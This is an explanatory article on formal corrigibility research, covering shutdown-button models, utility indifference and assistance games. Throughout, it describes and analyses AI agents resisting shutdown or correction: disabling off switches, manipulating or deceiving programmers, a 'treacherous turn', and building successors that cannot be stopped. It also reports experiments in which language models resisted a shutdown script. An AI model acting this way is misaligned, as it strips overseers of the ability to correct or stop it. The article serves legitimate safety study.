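# Two formal approaches to corrigibility: lists of requirements and games under uncertainty

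## Why a goal-directed system may resist shutdown

Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to tolerate or assist its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Ordinary software is corrigible because people can stop a misbehaving program, edit it and restart it. Researchers began studying corrigibility because they suspected that this would not hold for systems capable enough to plan around their makers, since a system pursuing almost any goal will do better at it by staying on. Two research groups in Berkeley, California, have built mathematical models of the problem. They share a starting point and a vocabulary from economics and probability theory, but they approach the problem differently.

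### Utility and belief

A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. For a coffee-fetching robot, the number might be 10 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so a trip to the kitchen that succeeds eight times in ten has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the available action with the highest average. When researchers in this field write that such an agent "prefers" something or "has an incentive" to do it, they mean that it has a higher expected utility, and are making no claim about feelings.

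A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before it sees the evidence. For example, a new household robot might start with a 50% probability that its owner prefers tea to coffee. *Updating* is revising those probabilities as evidence arrives, using Bayes' rule. Suppose tea drinkers reach for the tea tin on nine mornings in ten, and coffee drinkers on one in ten. A robot that sees its owner reach for the tin should raise its estimate from 50% to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%. The approach based on games under uncertainty relies heavily on updating, because in its models a person reaching for the off switch is also evidence about what that person wants.

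The case for describing machines as maximisers of expected utility rests on a theorem from economics. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) explained in *AGI-08 Talk* that an agent can be exploited if no combination of a utility function and probabilities fits its choices. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere it likes better. Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws, and so come closer to maximising expected utility whatever its original design. This prediction is contestable. The argument about shutdown does not depend on all of it, but it does require a system whose behaviour comes close to maximising something.

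### Why staying on serves almost any goal

The usual source for the argument is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which claims that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off if it were built without special precautions. The abstract posted before publication (Omohundro, 2007) defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives a shorter version of the argument. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing no chess, then the robot should try to stay on.

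The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), he wrote that a robot told only to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. In his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he summarized the reason as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

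Suppose the robot's utility is 10 if it gets the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and that it always succeeds if it keeps running. There is a one in ten chance that somebody switches it off on the way. It can disable the switch first, but this requires a short detour that reduces its utility by 0.2. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it disables the switch, its expected utility is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though its utility function contains no term for survival.

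In general, write V for the utility the agent expects if it keeps running and V₀ for the utility it expects if it is off. Let δ be the amount by which some act of resistance lowers the chance of shutdown, and c the cost of that act. The agent resists whenever

δ × (V − V₀) > c.

The argument could fail at any of these terms. For most goals V is larger than V₀, since a machine that is off achieves nothing more, but Omohundro allows for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. The cost c includes only what the utility function counts as a cost. Roboticists often tell nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" Omohundro (2013) replied in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a simple chess goal gives murder no negative weight. A chess robot that expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it therefore has a reason to kill the roboticist.

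Omohundro describes critics who call the argument anthropomorphic or think it holds only for creatures that evolved. Neither objection applies to the coffee calculation, which uses only a goal and some arithmetic. Stronger objections concern the term δ. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its programmers defined, so no amount of computing power will lead the program to strategies in the world outside the board. For such a program δ is always zero, because no move in chess affects the power supply.

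The Utrecht objection is right about chess programs, and people who worry about shutdown agree. In *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced the term to the field, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. They say the problem arises when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or talking the programmers out of pressing it. In its short entry on Russell's remark, the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, likewise says the agent must understand that the coffee will not come if the agent is not operating. The objection therefore limits the argument to systems whose plans take account of the world outside the game, but it gives no reason to think that such systems would behave differently from the coffee robot.

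The same reasoning applies to changing a system's goals. Omohundro argues that the chess robot would resist a change to its utility function that made it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess. Soares and colleagues generalise this to any agent that maximises a function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U*. Even if the agent understands their intention perfectly, it still judges the proposed correction by U, and so judges it to be bad. The agent therefore has reasons to hide the discrepancy, and in the worst case it would act as a U*-maximiser only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

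Designers might try to raise c by adding penalties for deception, for blocking the button, for building helpers that have no button, and so on. Soares and colleagues think this is generally unsatisfactory. A penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception, and they regard any code that runs such a search as dangerous even if the search finds nothing. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, that an intelligent machine would treat a barrier to self-modification as another problem to solve. Penalties raise c only for the forms of resistance that the designers thought of, and they don't change the gap between V and V₀, which both research groups tried to address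 instead.

### What corrigibility asks of an agent

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these four:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell the programmers about the breakage.
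4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, and it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

These requirements demand much more than obedience. An agent that stops on command but works to prevent the command from being given fails the second requirement, and one that stops while its copies keep running elsewhere fails the fourth. According to the paper, corrigibility is important enough that failure to produce it would be sufficient reason to abandon a project or a whole approach.

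The description is also informal. Words like "manipulate" and "assist" have no agreed mathematical definition, so nobody can check a proposed utility function against the list. Soares and colleagues therefore narrowed the question to an agent with a shutdown button, which they say "exhibits the problems of corrigibility in miniature". Shutdown is the simplest correction because the programmers only need to know that they want the machine to stop, not what the right goal would have been, and the only observation that matters to the agent is whether the button was pressed. This smaller problem keeps all the incentives to resist correction, since an agent can still disable the button, manipulate the people who might press it, or build a successor without one. For this case, Soares and colleagues could write out five formal requirements and test candidate utility functions against them.

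### Two groups and two questions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wrote *Corrigibility* with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI released the paper in October 2014 and announced it in *New paper*, which described corrigibility as a new problem area. The paper was presented at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. The work that followed is the *desiderata tradition*, named after the paper's word for its requirements.

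Russell's group is at the University of California, Berkeley. In August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), or CHAI, announced its launch under his leadership, with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project. The group's central text on shutdown is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016). It belongs to the *game tradition*, which works out a robot's behaviour by solving a game between the robot and a human. In lecture slides shown in 2020, Russell calls the general form an *assistance game*, in which the human and the robot share a single reward, the human's, but only the human knows what it is.

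Some researchers look for a utility function that meets a list of requirements, while others use games to work out what a robot would choose if it served a human whose preferences it did not know.

Both questions concern the gap between V and V₀. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that gives the agent nothing to gain from causing or preventing the press of the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot the goal of maximising value for the human, but made it unsure what that value is. If a sensible person reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot's plan is bad, and a robot that takes this evidence seriously will expect to do better by the human if it stops.

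The two groups also disagree about what a well-behaved machine should do when someone tries to stop it. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers' specification of the normal goal is a potentially flawed first attempt and "therefore untrusted", and they want the agent to shut down when the button is pressed. Russell rejects an unconditional rule of that kind. After his TED talk, the host asked whether one could hardwire a machine to comply whenever any human tries to switch it off. "That would be a terrible idea", Russell answered, and asked him to imagine sending a five-year-old somewhere in a self-driving car.

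Both groups present their models as simplifications. Soares and colleagues use a model with three time steps, in which the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They call such set-ups "toy models", do not expect to use these methods to attach literal shutdown buttons to anything, and think it quite likely that the eventual theory will look nothing like theirs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game with one human, one robot and one decision about a proposed action. They describe it as "intended to be as simple as possible" and compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game used to model many kinds of conflict between individual and joint interest. They are more hopeful than Soares and colleagues that their findings will carry over, and expect their qualitative results to generalise.

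How much a model's simplicity matters depends on the kind of result. If a utility function gives an agent reason to tamper with its shutdown button when it has only two moves, giving it more moves is unlikely to remove that reason. But a robot that defers in a one-round game might well stop deferring in a longer one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to one way this could happen. In their model, the robot learns about the objective only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it can from them, and then decide for itself.

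## Five requirements for accepting shutdown

To analyse the shutdown problem exactly, Soares and colleagues used a small model with one agent, one button and two decisions.

### Acting before and after the button

For example, the first action of a robot that paints rooms might be to start painting, to lock the door so that nobody can reach its shutdown button, or to build a second robot to help. It then observes whether its owners, who play the part of the programmers, have pressed the button. Its second action might be to keep painting or to switch itself off.

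The robot has a utility function U, which gives a number to every complete sequence of first action, observation and second action. For each first action and each observation, it finds the second action with the highest U. It then takes the first action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will follow with those second actions. It calculates expected utility using its own estimates of how likely a press is after each first action. If it thinks a locked door makes a press impossible, it gives a press zero probability after locking the door.

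This model represents the programmers only as a probability that they press the shutdown button. It gives them no reasons for pressing, so the agent, unlike the one in the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, learns nothing from a press about what they want.

The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their untrusted first attempt at writing down their goals. The shutdown function, U_S, ranks outcomes by how well the agent has shut down. The task is to combine the two into a single function U, so that an agent maximising U responds properly to the shutdown button without further supervision.

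Soares and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to assume the programmers already have U_S. A program on a single computer can shut down by saving its state and turning off the power. But an agent that has started constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its heavy machinery at once. If it had to take down the half-finished work, parts of the agent would need to keep running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues set this difficulty aside to isolate the question of incentives.

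### The five desiderata

Soares and colleagues say that U must meet at least these requirements:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
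5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

A robot that notices its shutdown button being pressed and carries on painting violates the requirement to shut down. A robot that always stops when the button is pressed meets that requirement, but if it locks the door beforehand or talks its owners out of pressing, it violates the requirement not to prevent a press. The requirement not to cause a press rules out a robot that pushes its own button at the start of every job, or misbehaves until somebody else pushes it. The requirement about successors rules out a robot that stops on command while its helper goes on painting. The requirement to work normally is included because a robot that never moved would satisfy the other four.

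The requirements are about incentives, so good conduct alone does not satisfy them. Soares and colleagues would call a robot badly designed if it had a reason to lock the door, even if it could not reach the lock. They reject penalties for deception for the same reason.

The list is also incomplete. Their informal description of corrigibility included repairing a broken shutdown button or reporting the damage, but none of the five requirements covers this. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), the independent researcher Koen Holtman constructed agents that he says satisfy all five. He added in a revision that he had since found a case where an agent provably satisfies them but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like.

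Two of the requirements also conflict. Making the helper robot respond to the button takes time that the first robot could spend painting. The requirement to maximise U_N favours skipping this work, but the rule about successors requires it. The list does not specify how much time the robot should give up. Soares and colleagues point out that "at all costs" would be a bad answer, because an agent might then use valuable resources checking over and over that it could still shut down.

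### A fixed payoff for shutting down

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to give the agent a fixed utility for obeying. If the button is not pressed, U equals U_N. If it is pressed, U equals a constant c_high when the agent shuts down and a smaller constant c_low when it does not. The agent therefore always shuts down after a press, which meets the first requirement.

The size of c_high matters a great deal before the button is pressed, because when the agent chooses its first action, it compares c_high with the utility it expects from carrying on. It doesn't affect what the agent does after the press. A fixed payoff lets the programmers set V₀, the utility of being off, and two theorems in the 2015 paper describe what happens if they set it badly.

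Theorem 1 concerns an action that lowers the agent's utility under U_N but makes a press less likely. If c_high is below some threshold, the agent takes this action instead of its default. Theorem 2 concerns an action that also lowers utility under U_N but makes a press more likely. The agent takes that action if c_high is above some threshold.

The following example is not from the paper, and its numbers are invented. Suppose painting the room gives the robot a utility of 10, and its owners dislike the colour enough to press the button with probability 0.4. Locking the door reduces the robot's utility by 1 and lowers the probability of a press to 0. Spilling paint on the carpet, to make the owners run for the button, also reduces its utility by 1 but raises the probability to 0.9.

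| First action | Probability of a press | Utility if no press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 0.4 | 10 | 6 + 0.4 × c_high |
| Lock the door | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Spill paint | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × c_high |

Locking the door beats painting when 9 > 6 + 0.4 × c_high, so when c_high is below 7.5. Spilling paint beats painting when 0.9 + 0.9 × c_high > 6 + 0.4 × c_high, so when c_high is above 10.2. Between 7.5 and 10.2, the robot paints and accepts whatever its owners decide.

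The proof of Theorem 1 gives the lower threshold directly. The threshold is the value of the resisting action when there is no press, which is 9, minus a fraction. The fraction's numerator is the cost of resisting (1) times the probability of no press under the default action (0.6), and its denominator is the amount by which resisting lowers the chance of a press (0.4). This gives 9 − (1 × 0.6) / 0.4 = 7.5, as before.

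The safe range exists only because interference carries a penalty in utility. If the penalty is 0.1 each for locking the door and spilling paint, the range shrinks to between 9.75 and 10.02. If there is no penalty, only 10 is left. The upper limit stays close to 10 because the penalty for a spill rarely applies. After a press, U depends only on whether the robot shuts down, so the spill lowers its utility only in the one case in ten where the owners leave the button alone. If a spill always led to a press, the upper limit would be exactly 10, however large the penalty.

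Soares and colleagues note that the less an agent loses by manipulation, the closer the payoff must come to the balancing value. A more capable agent can usually interfere with less loss to itself, so a payoff that worked for a clumsy robot could fail for a cleverer one with the same goals.

Too large a payoff for shutdown may be more dangerous than too small a one. People use the button to stop harmful behaviour, so an agent that wants it pressed but cannot reach it has a reason to behave harmfully. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent might do so deliberately.

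For this simple case they recommend setting c_high equal to the most utility the agent could get without a press. In the painting example that is 10, which makes painting worth 10, locking the door 9 and spilling paint 9.9. The robot then has no reason to interfere. But the programmers have to know the right number before they start the agent.

Holtman found the same balance in a simulation with many time steps. His agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button that tells it to stop making them. The agent can divert some of its production into lobbying for an earlier or later press. It lobbied for a later press when each electric car made after the press earned less than 2, for an earlier press when each earned more than 2, and for neither when each earned exactly 2. Holtman tried values 0.5 apart, so the simulation does not show how wide the safe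 range was. He also explains that people cannot wait to choose the figure until they press the button, because the agent would then have a reason to lobby over the figure. Soares and colleagues addressed this by replacing the fixed payoff with a correction term that the agent calculates for itself.

The theorems do not define manipulation. An agent might take extra trouble to make its helper obey the button, and this might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press it. This has the same form as locking the door, since the agent gives something up and a press becomes less likely, but nobody would object to it. Soares and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that some manipulative actions have this form.

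### Thornley's narrower problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) cut the list to three requirements. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue goals competently. Thornley combines the bans on preventing and causing a press, drops the separate rule about successors, and asks for competence where Soares and colleagues asked the agent to maximise U_N.

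Thornley concentrates on a button because alignment, which he defines as creating agents that always do what people want, could be hard. If the button always works, stays under human control and always stops the agent, people can shut the agent down without first solving alignment. Requiring only competence lets him cover more kinds of agent than the 2015 theorems, which apply to agents that maximise expected utility. Developers now create the most capable systems by deep learning, which Thornley describes as an enormous automated process of trial and error. Nobody writes a U for such a system that could be checked against the five requirements, so Thornley instead asks what follows from an agent's preferences.

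His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. He assumes six conditions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it thinks at least one step ahead, and that tampering with the button does not matter to it in itself. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. This extends the 2015 result to agents without numerical utilities.

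The Second Theorem is about how often an agent will have a preference about when it shuts down. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. Among lives of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it can also rank every pair of lives consistently, then each short life can be exactly as good as at most one long life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be neutral about at most 6, so it has a preference in at least 30. As with the payoff of 10, any small change to either side ends the agent's neutrality. Thornley's own design avoids this problem by dropping the assumption that the agent can rank every pair.

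In the painting example, tampering required too large a sacrifice to be worthwhile between 7.5 and 10.2. Thornley's Third Theorem counts against relying on this to prevent tampering. On mild assumptions, an agent patient enough to give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown and discover 101 facts afterwards. More patient agents will give up more to control the button, and an agent with no patience would be of little use.

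Dropping the rule about successors is harder to defend. Thornley counts an agent as preventing shutdown if it creates versions of itself that ignore the button, so his ban covers deliberate evasion, but it does not clearly cover neglect. Suppose the painting robot builds a helper with no stop function because adding one would take an extra hour. The robot is not trying to prevent shutdown, it shuts down when told, and it paints competently, so it seems to meet all three of Thornley's conditions. But the helper keeps painting after the owners press the button.

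Carey and Everitt (2023) address this in *Human Control* through their definition of shutdown. As in the 2015 model, the agent makes a decision, a human gives an instruction, and the agent decides again. But they separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which covers the agent and any subagents. By this definition, the robot with the careless helper has not shut down. Thornley's shorter list is adequate if "shut down" has this wider meaning. Otherwise, it still needs the rule about successors.

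### Circumstances, requests and causing shutdown

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes three changes to Thornley's list in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In circumstances C, his agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent requests. Otherwise, it must pursue goals competently. Thorstad wants to know whether the difficulty of shutdown supports the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so he is interested in circumstances where the agent's actions would lead to one.

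Thorstad limits the requirements to particular circumstances because different responses to shutdown may be desirable in different situations, as in Russell's example of a five-year-old in a self-driving car. This limit also suits Thorstad's question, since a system that resists interruption halfway through a harmless task might still stop if continuing would be catastrophic.

Requiring an agent to obey only in dangerous circumstances is less useful as a specification for engineers. People will often press the button because they suspect that something is wrong, without knowing what would happen if they didn't. The agent would have to recognise dangerous circumstances using the same beliefs and goals whose possible flaws made the button necessary. The obvious way to ensure that it obeys in those circumstances is to build it to obey in all circumstances, which is the original requirement.

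Replacing the button with a request seems a small change, since a "press" in the general form of the 2015 model can be any set of observations, including a spoken sentence. The timing matters more. Thorstad puts the request before the agent's first action, whereas the painting robot decides whether to lock the door before anybody has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A preference for carrying on does not determine what an agent will do once someone has asked it to stop. The request is also evidence that carrying on could end badly, a point Thorstad credits to the work of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and an agent that cares about human preferences has a further reason to comply.

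Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on whether language models comply with requests. Thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. This is good evidence that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. But as Thorstad says, no harm would result whether or not the models shut down, so we can learn little from the experiment about his own catastrophic case.

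Thorstad's argument about requests also doesn't address what an agent does before a request arrives. An agent that expects a request can act first, for example by locking the door. Thorstad's own list still bans preventing requests, so he too needs an agent that behaves well before anyone has asked it to stop. And a request gives an agent reason to stop only if the agent cares about what the request reveals. If the robot values only painted walls, it learns that its owners object but has no reason to care. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects agents to be so indifferent to human preferences has to argue for it. That is fair if the claim is a prediction. But Soares and colleagues were looking for a design that would be safe even if U_N turned out to be wrong, so they cannot assume that U_N includes the right kind of concern.

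Thorstad's last change is to drop the ban on causing shutdown requests. He does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. If the painting robot discovers that its paint gives off poisonous fumes, for example, it should tell its owners, even though they will then probably press the button. Read literally, the 2015 ban counts against any U that rewards such a warning. Carey and Everitt go further. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises one of their conditions as requiring the agent to make sure it receives a shutdown order whenever continuing has an expected utility below zero.

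But without any ban, Thorstad's three requirements do not exclude the robot that spills paint to frighten its owners. People who want agents to seek shutdown have had to take this problem seriously. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, and making it do useful work to gain access to the button. They treat the manipulation of humans as a major challenge to their proposal, although they argue that it is less serious than it looks. They also mention the danger that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with much of the population. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores a similar design and adds that such an AI might first create other powerful systems to make sure that its shutdown succeeded, or might delay while it rearranged the world in its favour. He therefore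 wants it to shut down "gracefully and quickly", but acknowledges that this is hard to specify precisely.

A better rule would allow the robot to warn its owners about the fumes but forbid it to spill the paint. Both actions make the owners more likely to press the button, so the rule would have to distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. Soares and colleagues' formal model cannot do this, because it represents the owners only by their probability of pressing the button.

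## Utility indifference and its failures

A fixed utility for shutting down has to match the utility the agent could get by carrying on, which changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent between the two and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more under U_N, so it gains a reason to prevent its shutdown, while an agent that suffers a loss gains a reason to cause it. *Utility indifference* replaces the fixed number with a correction term in the utility function, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed.

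### Changing values instead of beliefs

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces utility indifference to a technical report he wrote in 2010. People had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would ever press its off button, so that it would not plan around the button. Armstrong objected that "nobody will press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that a false belief could have unpredictable effects in a very capable system. He proposed changing the system's values instead of its beliefs.

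In his version, the button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event either lets it through or blocks it. The designers change the utility function so that a world where the signal gets through has the same utility as an otherwise identical world where it doesn't. The AI then gains nothing by stopping the signal. The designers can make the chance of blocking tiny, so the button works in practice. They also don't need to understand the rest of the utility function, which is useful if they don't trust it.

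An AI built this way acts as if the signal never gets through, although it knows the signal almost always does. Armstrong acknowledges that the AI would have no reason to protect the button and might dismantle it for raw materials.

He later extended the method to agents whose goal changes from one utility function to another. The agent receives a correction for what it loses or gains by switching. It pursues only the old goal before the switch and only the new one afterwards. The 2015 shutdown design applies this method to U_N and U_S.

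### The correction term

If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N. If somebody does, U equals U_S + f(a₁), where a₁ is the agent's first action and

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

E stands for expected utility, and the vertical bar means "given". The first part is a bonus that compensates the agent for the utility it would have expected under U_N without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second part is a penalty that subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

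Suppose a clean shutdown is worth 3 to the painting robot under U_S. If the robot paints, its bonus is 10 and its penalty is 3, so f is 7. If someone then presses the button, it gets 3 + 7 = 10, the same as without a press. If it spills paint first, the bonus falls to 9 and f to 6, so it gets 9 with or without a press. The spill was worth 9.9 under a fixed payoff of 10, but it is now worth 9 however likely a press is. Making a clean shutdown worth 300 instead of 3 would not change these totals, since the penalty would cancel the difference.

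The penalty f can be calculated even though its definition looks circular. It depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, and U contains f. But by the time of the press, the agent has already taken its first action, so f(a₁) adds the same number to every remaining option and doesn't change which is best. After a press, the agent therefore takes the action with the highest U_S, which we can identify without knowing f.

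### What the design achieves

Soares and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove Theorem 3, that once the button is pressed, the agent behaves like one that maximises U_S. The design therefore meets the requirement to shut down.

According to Theorem 4, the agent chooses between first actions by comparing their expected U_N given no press. Soares and colleagues prove this by calculating the value of each branch. Without a press, an action is worth E[U_N | no press; a₁]. With a press, the penalty cancels the expected value of U_S and leaves only the bonus, which is the same quantity. Since both branches are worth the same, their probabilities don't matter. The agent will not give up any U_N just to make a press more or less likely, so it no longer has those reasons to lock the door or spill paint.

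By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed that nobody would press the button. If nobody does press it, the agent continues to maximise U_N. The design therefore reproduces the effects of the belief that Armstrong had refused to program in, and its main failures follow from this.

### No price for obedient successors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can build a helper with or without a stop function. Adding the stop function takes time, which reduces the robot's utility under U_N from 10 to 9.9. U_S gives 3 for a clean shutdown and −1,000 if the helper keeps running after someone presses the shutdown button.

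| Helper | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | f | U after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 9.9 | 3 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Without a stop function | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The robot builds the helper that nobody can stop. Shutdown would then go very badly, but subtracting its large negative value produces a positive correction that fully offsets the loss. Theorem 6 generalises this. If one action is even slightly better under U_N given no press, the agent takes it, however much worse it is under U_S given a press. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery halt on command.

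Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a reference site that covers AI alignment, draws the general lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." It also describes a dilemma for an agent that makes a series of choices and recalculates the correction as it goes. If the utility function does not allow for these recalculations, the agent will disapprove of the corrections its future versions use. If it does, the refund returns, and an agent that can rewrite itself would then delete its own shutdown function for the smallest gain.

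Armstrong accepts that his agent would sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this. He thought a small change might stop such agents from neglecting their switching mechanism or building successors without one. Soares and colleagues wrote that agents using Armstrong's version would already preserve their shutdown behaviour, but would still take bad gambles, as if they held false beliefs.

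### Shutdown after bad news

The 2015 design can also make an agent gamble. In the paper's example, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, it learns nothing about the coin from the absence of a press, so the expected U_N given no press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, there is no press only when the coin lands heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. By Theorem 4, the agent builds the arm.

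The coin still lands tails half the time. When it does, the arm presses the button, and the bonus gives the agent the same utility as if the coin had landed heads. The agent has arranged to be shut down after bad news, and it treats this as preventing the bad news. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would indicate about the world.

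Theorem 4 doesn't rule this out. It shows that the agent gains nothing from changing only the probability of a press, but the arm lets the agent change which outcomes come with a press. The agent could make a bet with a tiny chance of winning and arrange to be shut down if it loses. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointing result, so that people would press the button for it. It also has a reason to remove any mechanism that would shut it down after good news. If the programmers tend to press the button after events that rate very highly under the untrusted U_N, the agent has a reason to change the programmers.

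Holtman reproduced this failure in his car factory simulation. His agent could take a gamble that doubled one step's production if it won and cut it to zero if it lost. An arm pressed the button after a loss. With a correction based on the 2015 formula, the agent gambled at every probability of winning he tried, including 30%. He also found that the bonus is undefined when the agent is certain that a press is coming, because "no press" then has zero probability and the formula can't condition on it. His simulator treated undefined values as zero, and the agent went back to lobbying for a later press.

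### What the 2015 paper proved

The design meets the requirement to shut down when told. It violates the requirements not to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button in cases like the coin toss, although it removes the simpler reasons for doing either. It completely fails the requirement about successors. It meets the requirement to maximise U_N otherwise, if "otherwise" means acting as though no press will come, but acting that way also leads it to build the arm.

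The requirement about successors conflicts with this strict reading of normal work. A U_N-maximiser that expects nobody to press the button will choose a helper without a stop function to gain the extra 0.1. Any agent that always makes the same first choice as this maximiser must therefore choose that helper too, whatever correction term its designers use. A successful design has to let the prospect of shutdown affect the agent's work before anybody presses the button.

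Theorems 3 to 6 show that one formula fails in a model with three time steps, but they don't prove that every way of combining U_N and U_S must fail. Soares and colleagues said only that "it seems possible" that no simple combination of this form will work. They thought counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem and that the successor problem looked "trickier to fix". They also suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, but did not know what could replace it.

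### Intervening on the button

With counterfactual reasoning, the agent calculates what would happen if something held the button unpressed, rather than what to expect if it finds that nobody has pressed it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this an intervention, written do(no press). It sets the button's state without treating that state as evidence about its causes. If the agent has built the arm, finding the button unpressed shows that the coin landed heads, but holding the button unpressed leaves the chance of heads at one half. On this calculation, building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

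But changing the averages inside f is not enough. The bonus for building the arm would fall from 10 to 5, but the agent would still get 10 when the coin landed heads and 5 when it landed tails. That averages 7.5, which is still more than the agent gets by watching. The bonus has to depend on the actual toss. After tails and a press, it must equal what U_N would have given after tails and no press, which is 0. Building the arm is then worth 5. Armstrong's original wire had the same effect, because it matched each world to one that differed only in whether the signal got through.

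This fixes the coin example but not the helper example, because the agent still ignores U_S when it chooses its first action. The programmers could give U_S a fixed weight in that choice, whatever the real chance of a press. With equal weights, the helper with a stop function is worth (9.9 + 3) / 2 = 6.45 and the helper without one is worth (10 − 1,000) / 2 = −495, so the robot adds the stop function. But the programmers have to choose the weight, and if it is too low, the robot will neglect shutdown whenever its normal work offers a large enough gain. A weight that is too high will make the robot spend too much time preparing for shutdown.

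Fixed weights also need the causal calculation. Arbital imagines an AI that uses ordinary conditional probabilities and treats a button press as having a fixed 25% probability. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The AI takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if the asteroid hits and not otherwise. Given no press, Earth is safe, so the 75% of the calculation that assumes no press looks much better, even though the asteroid's course has not changed.

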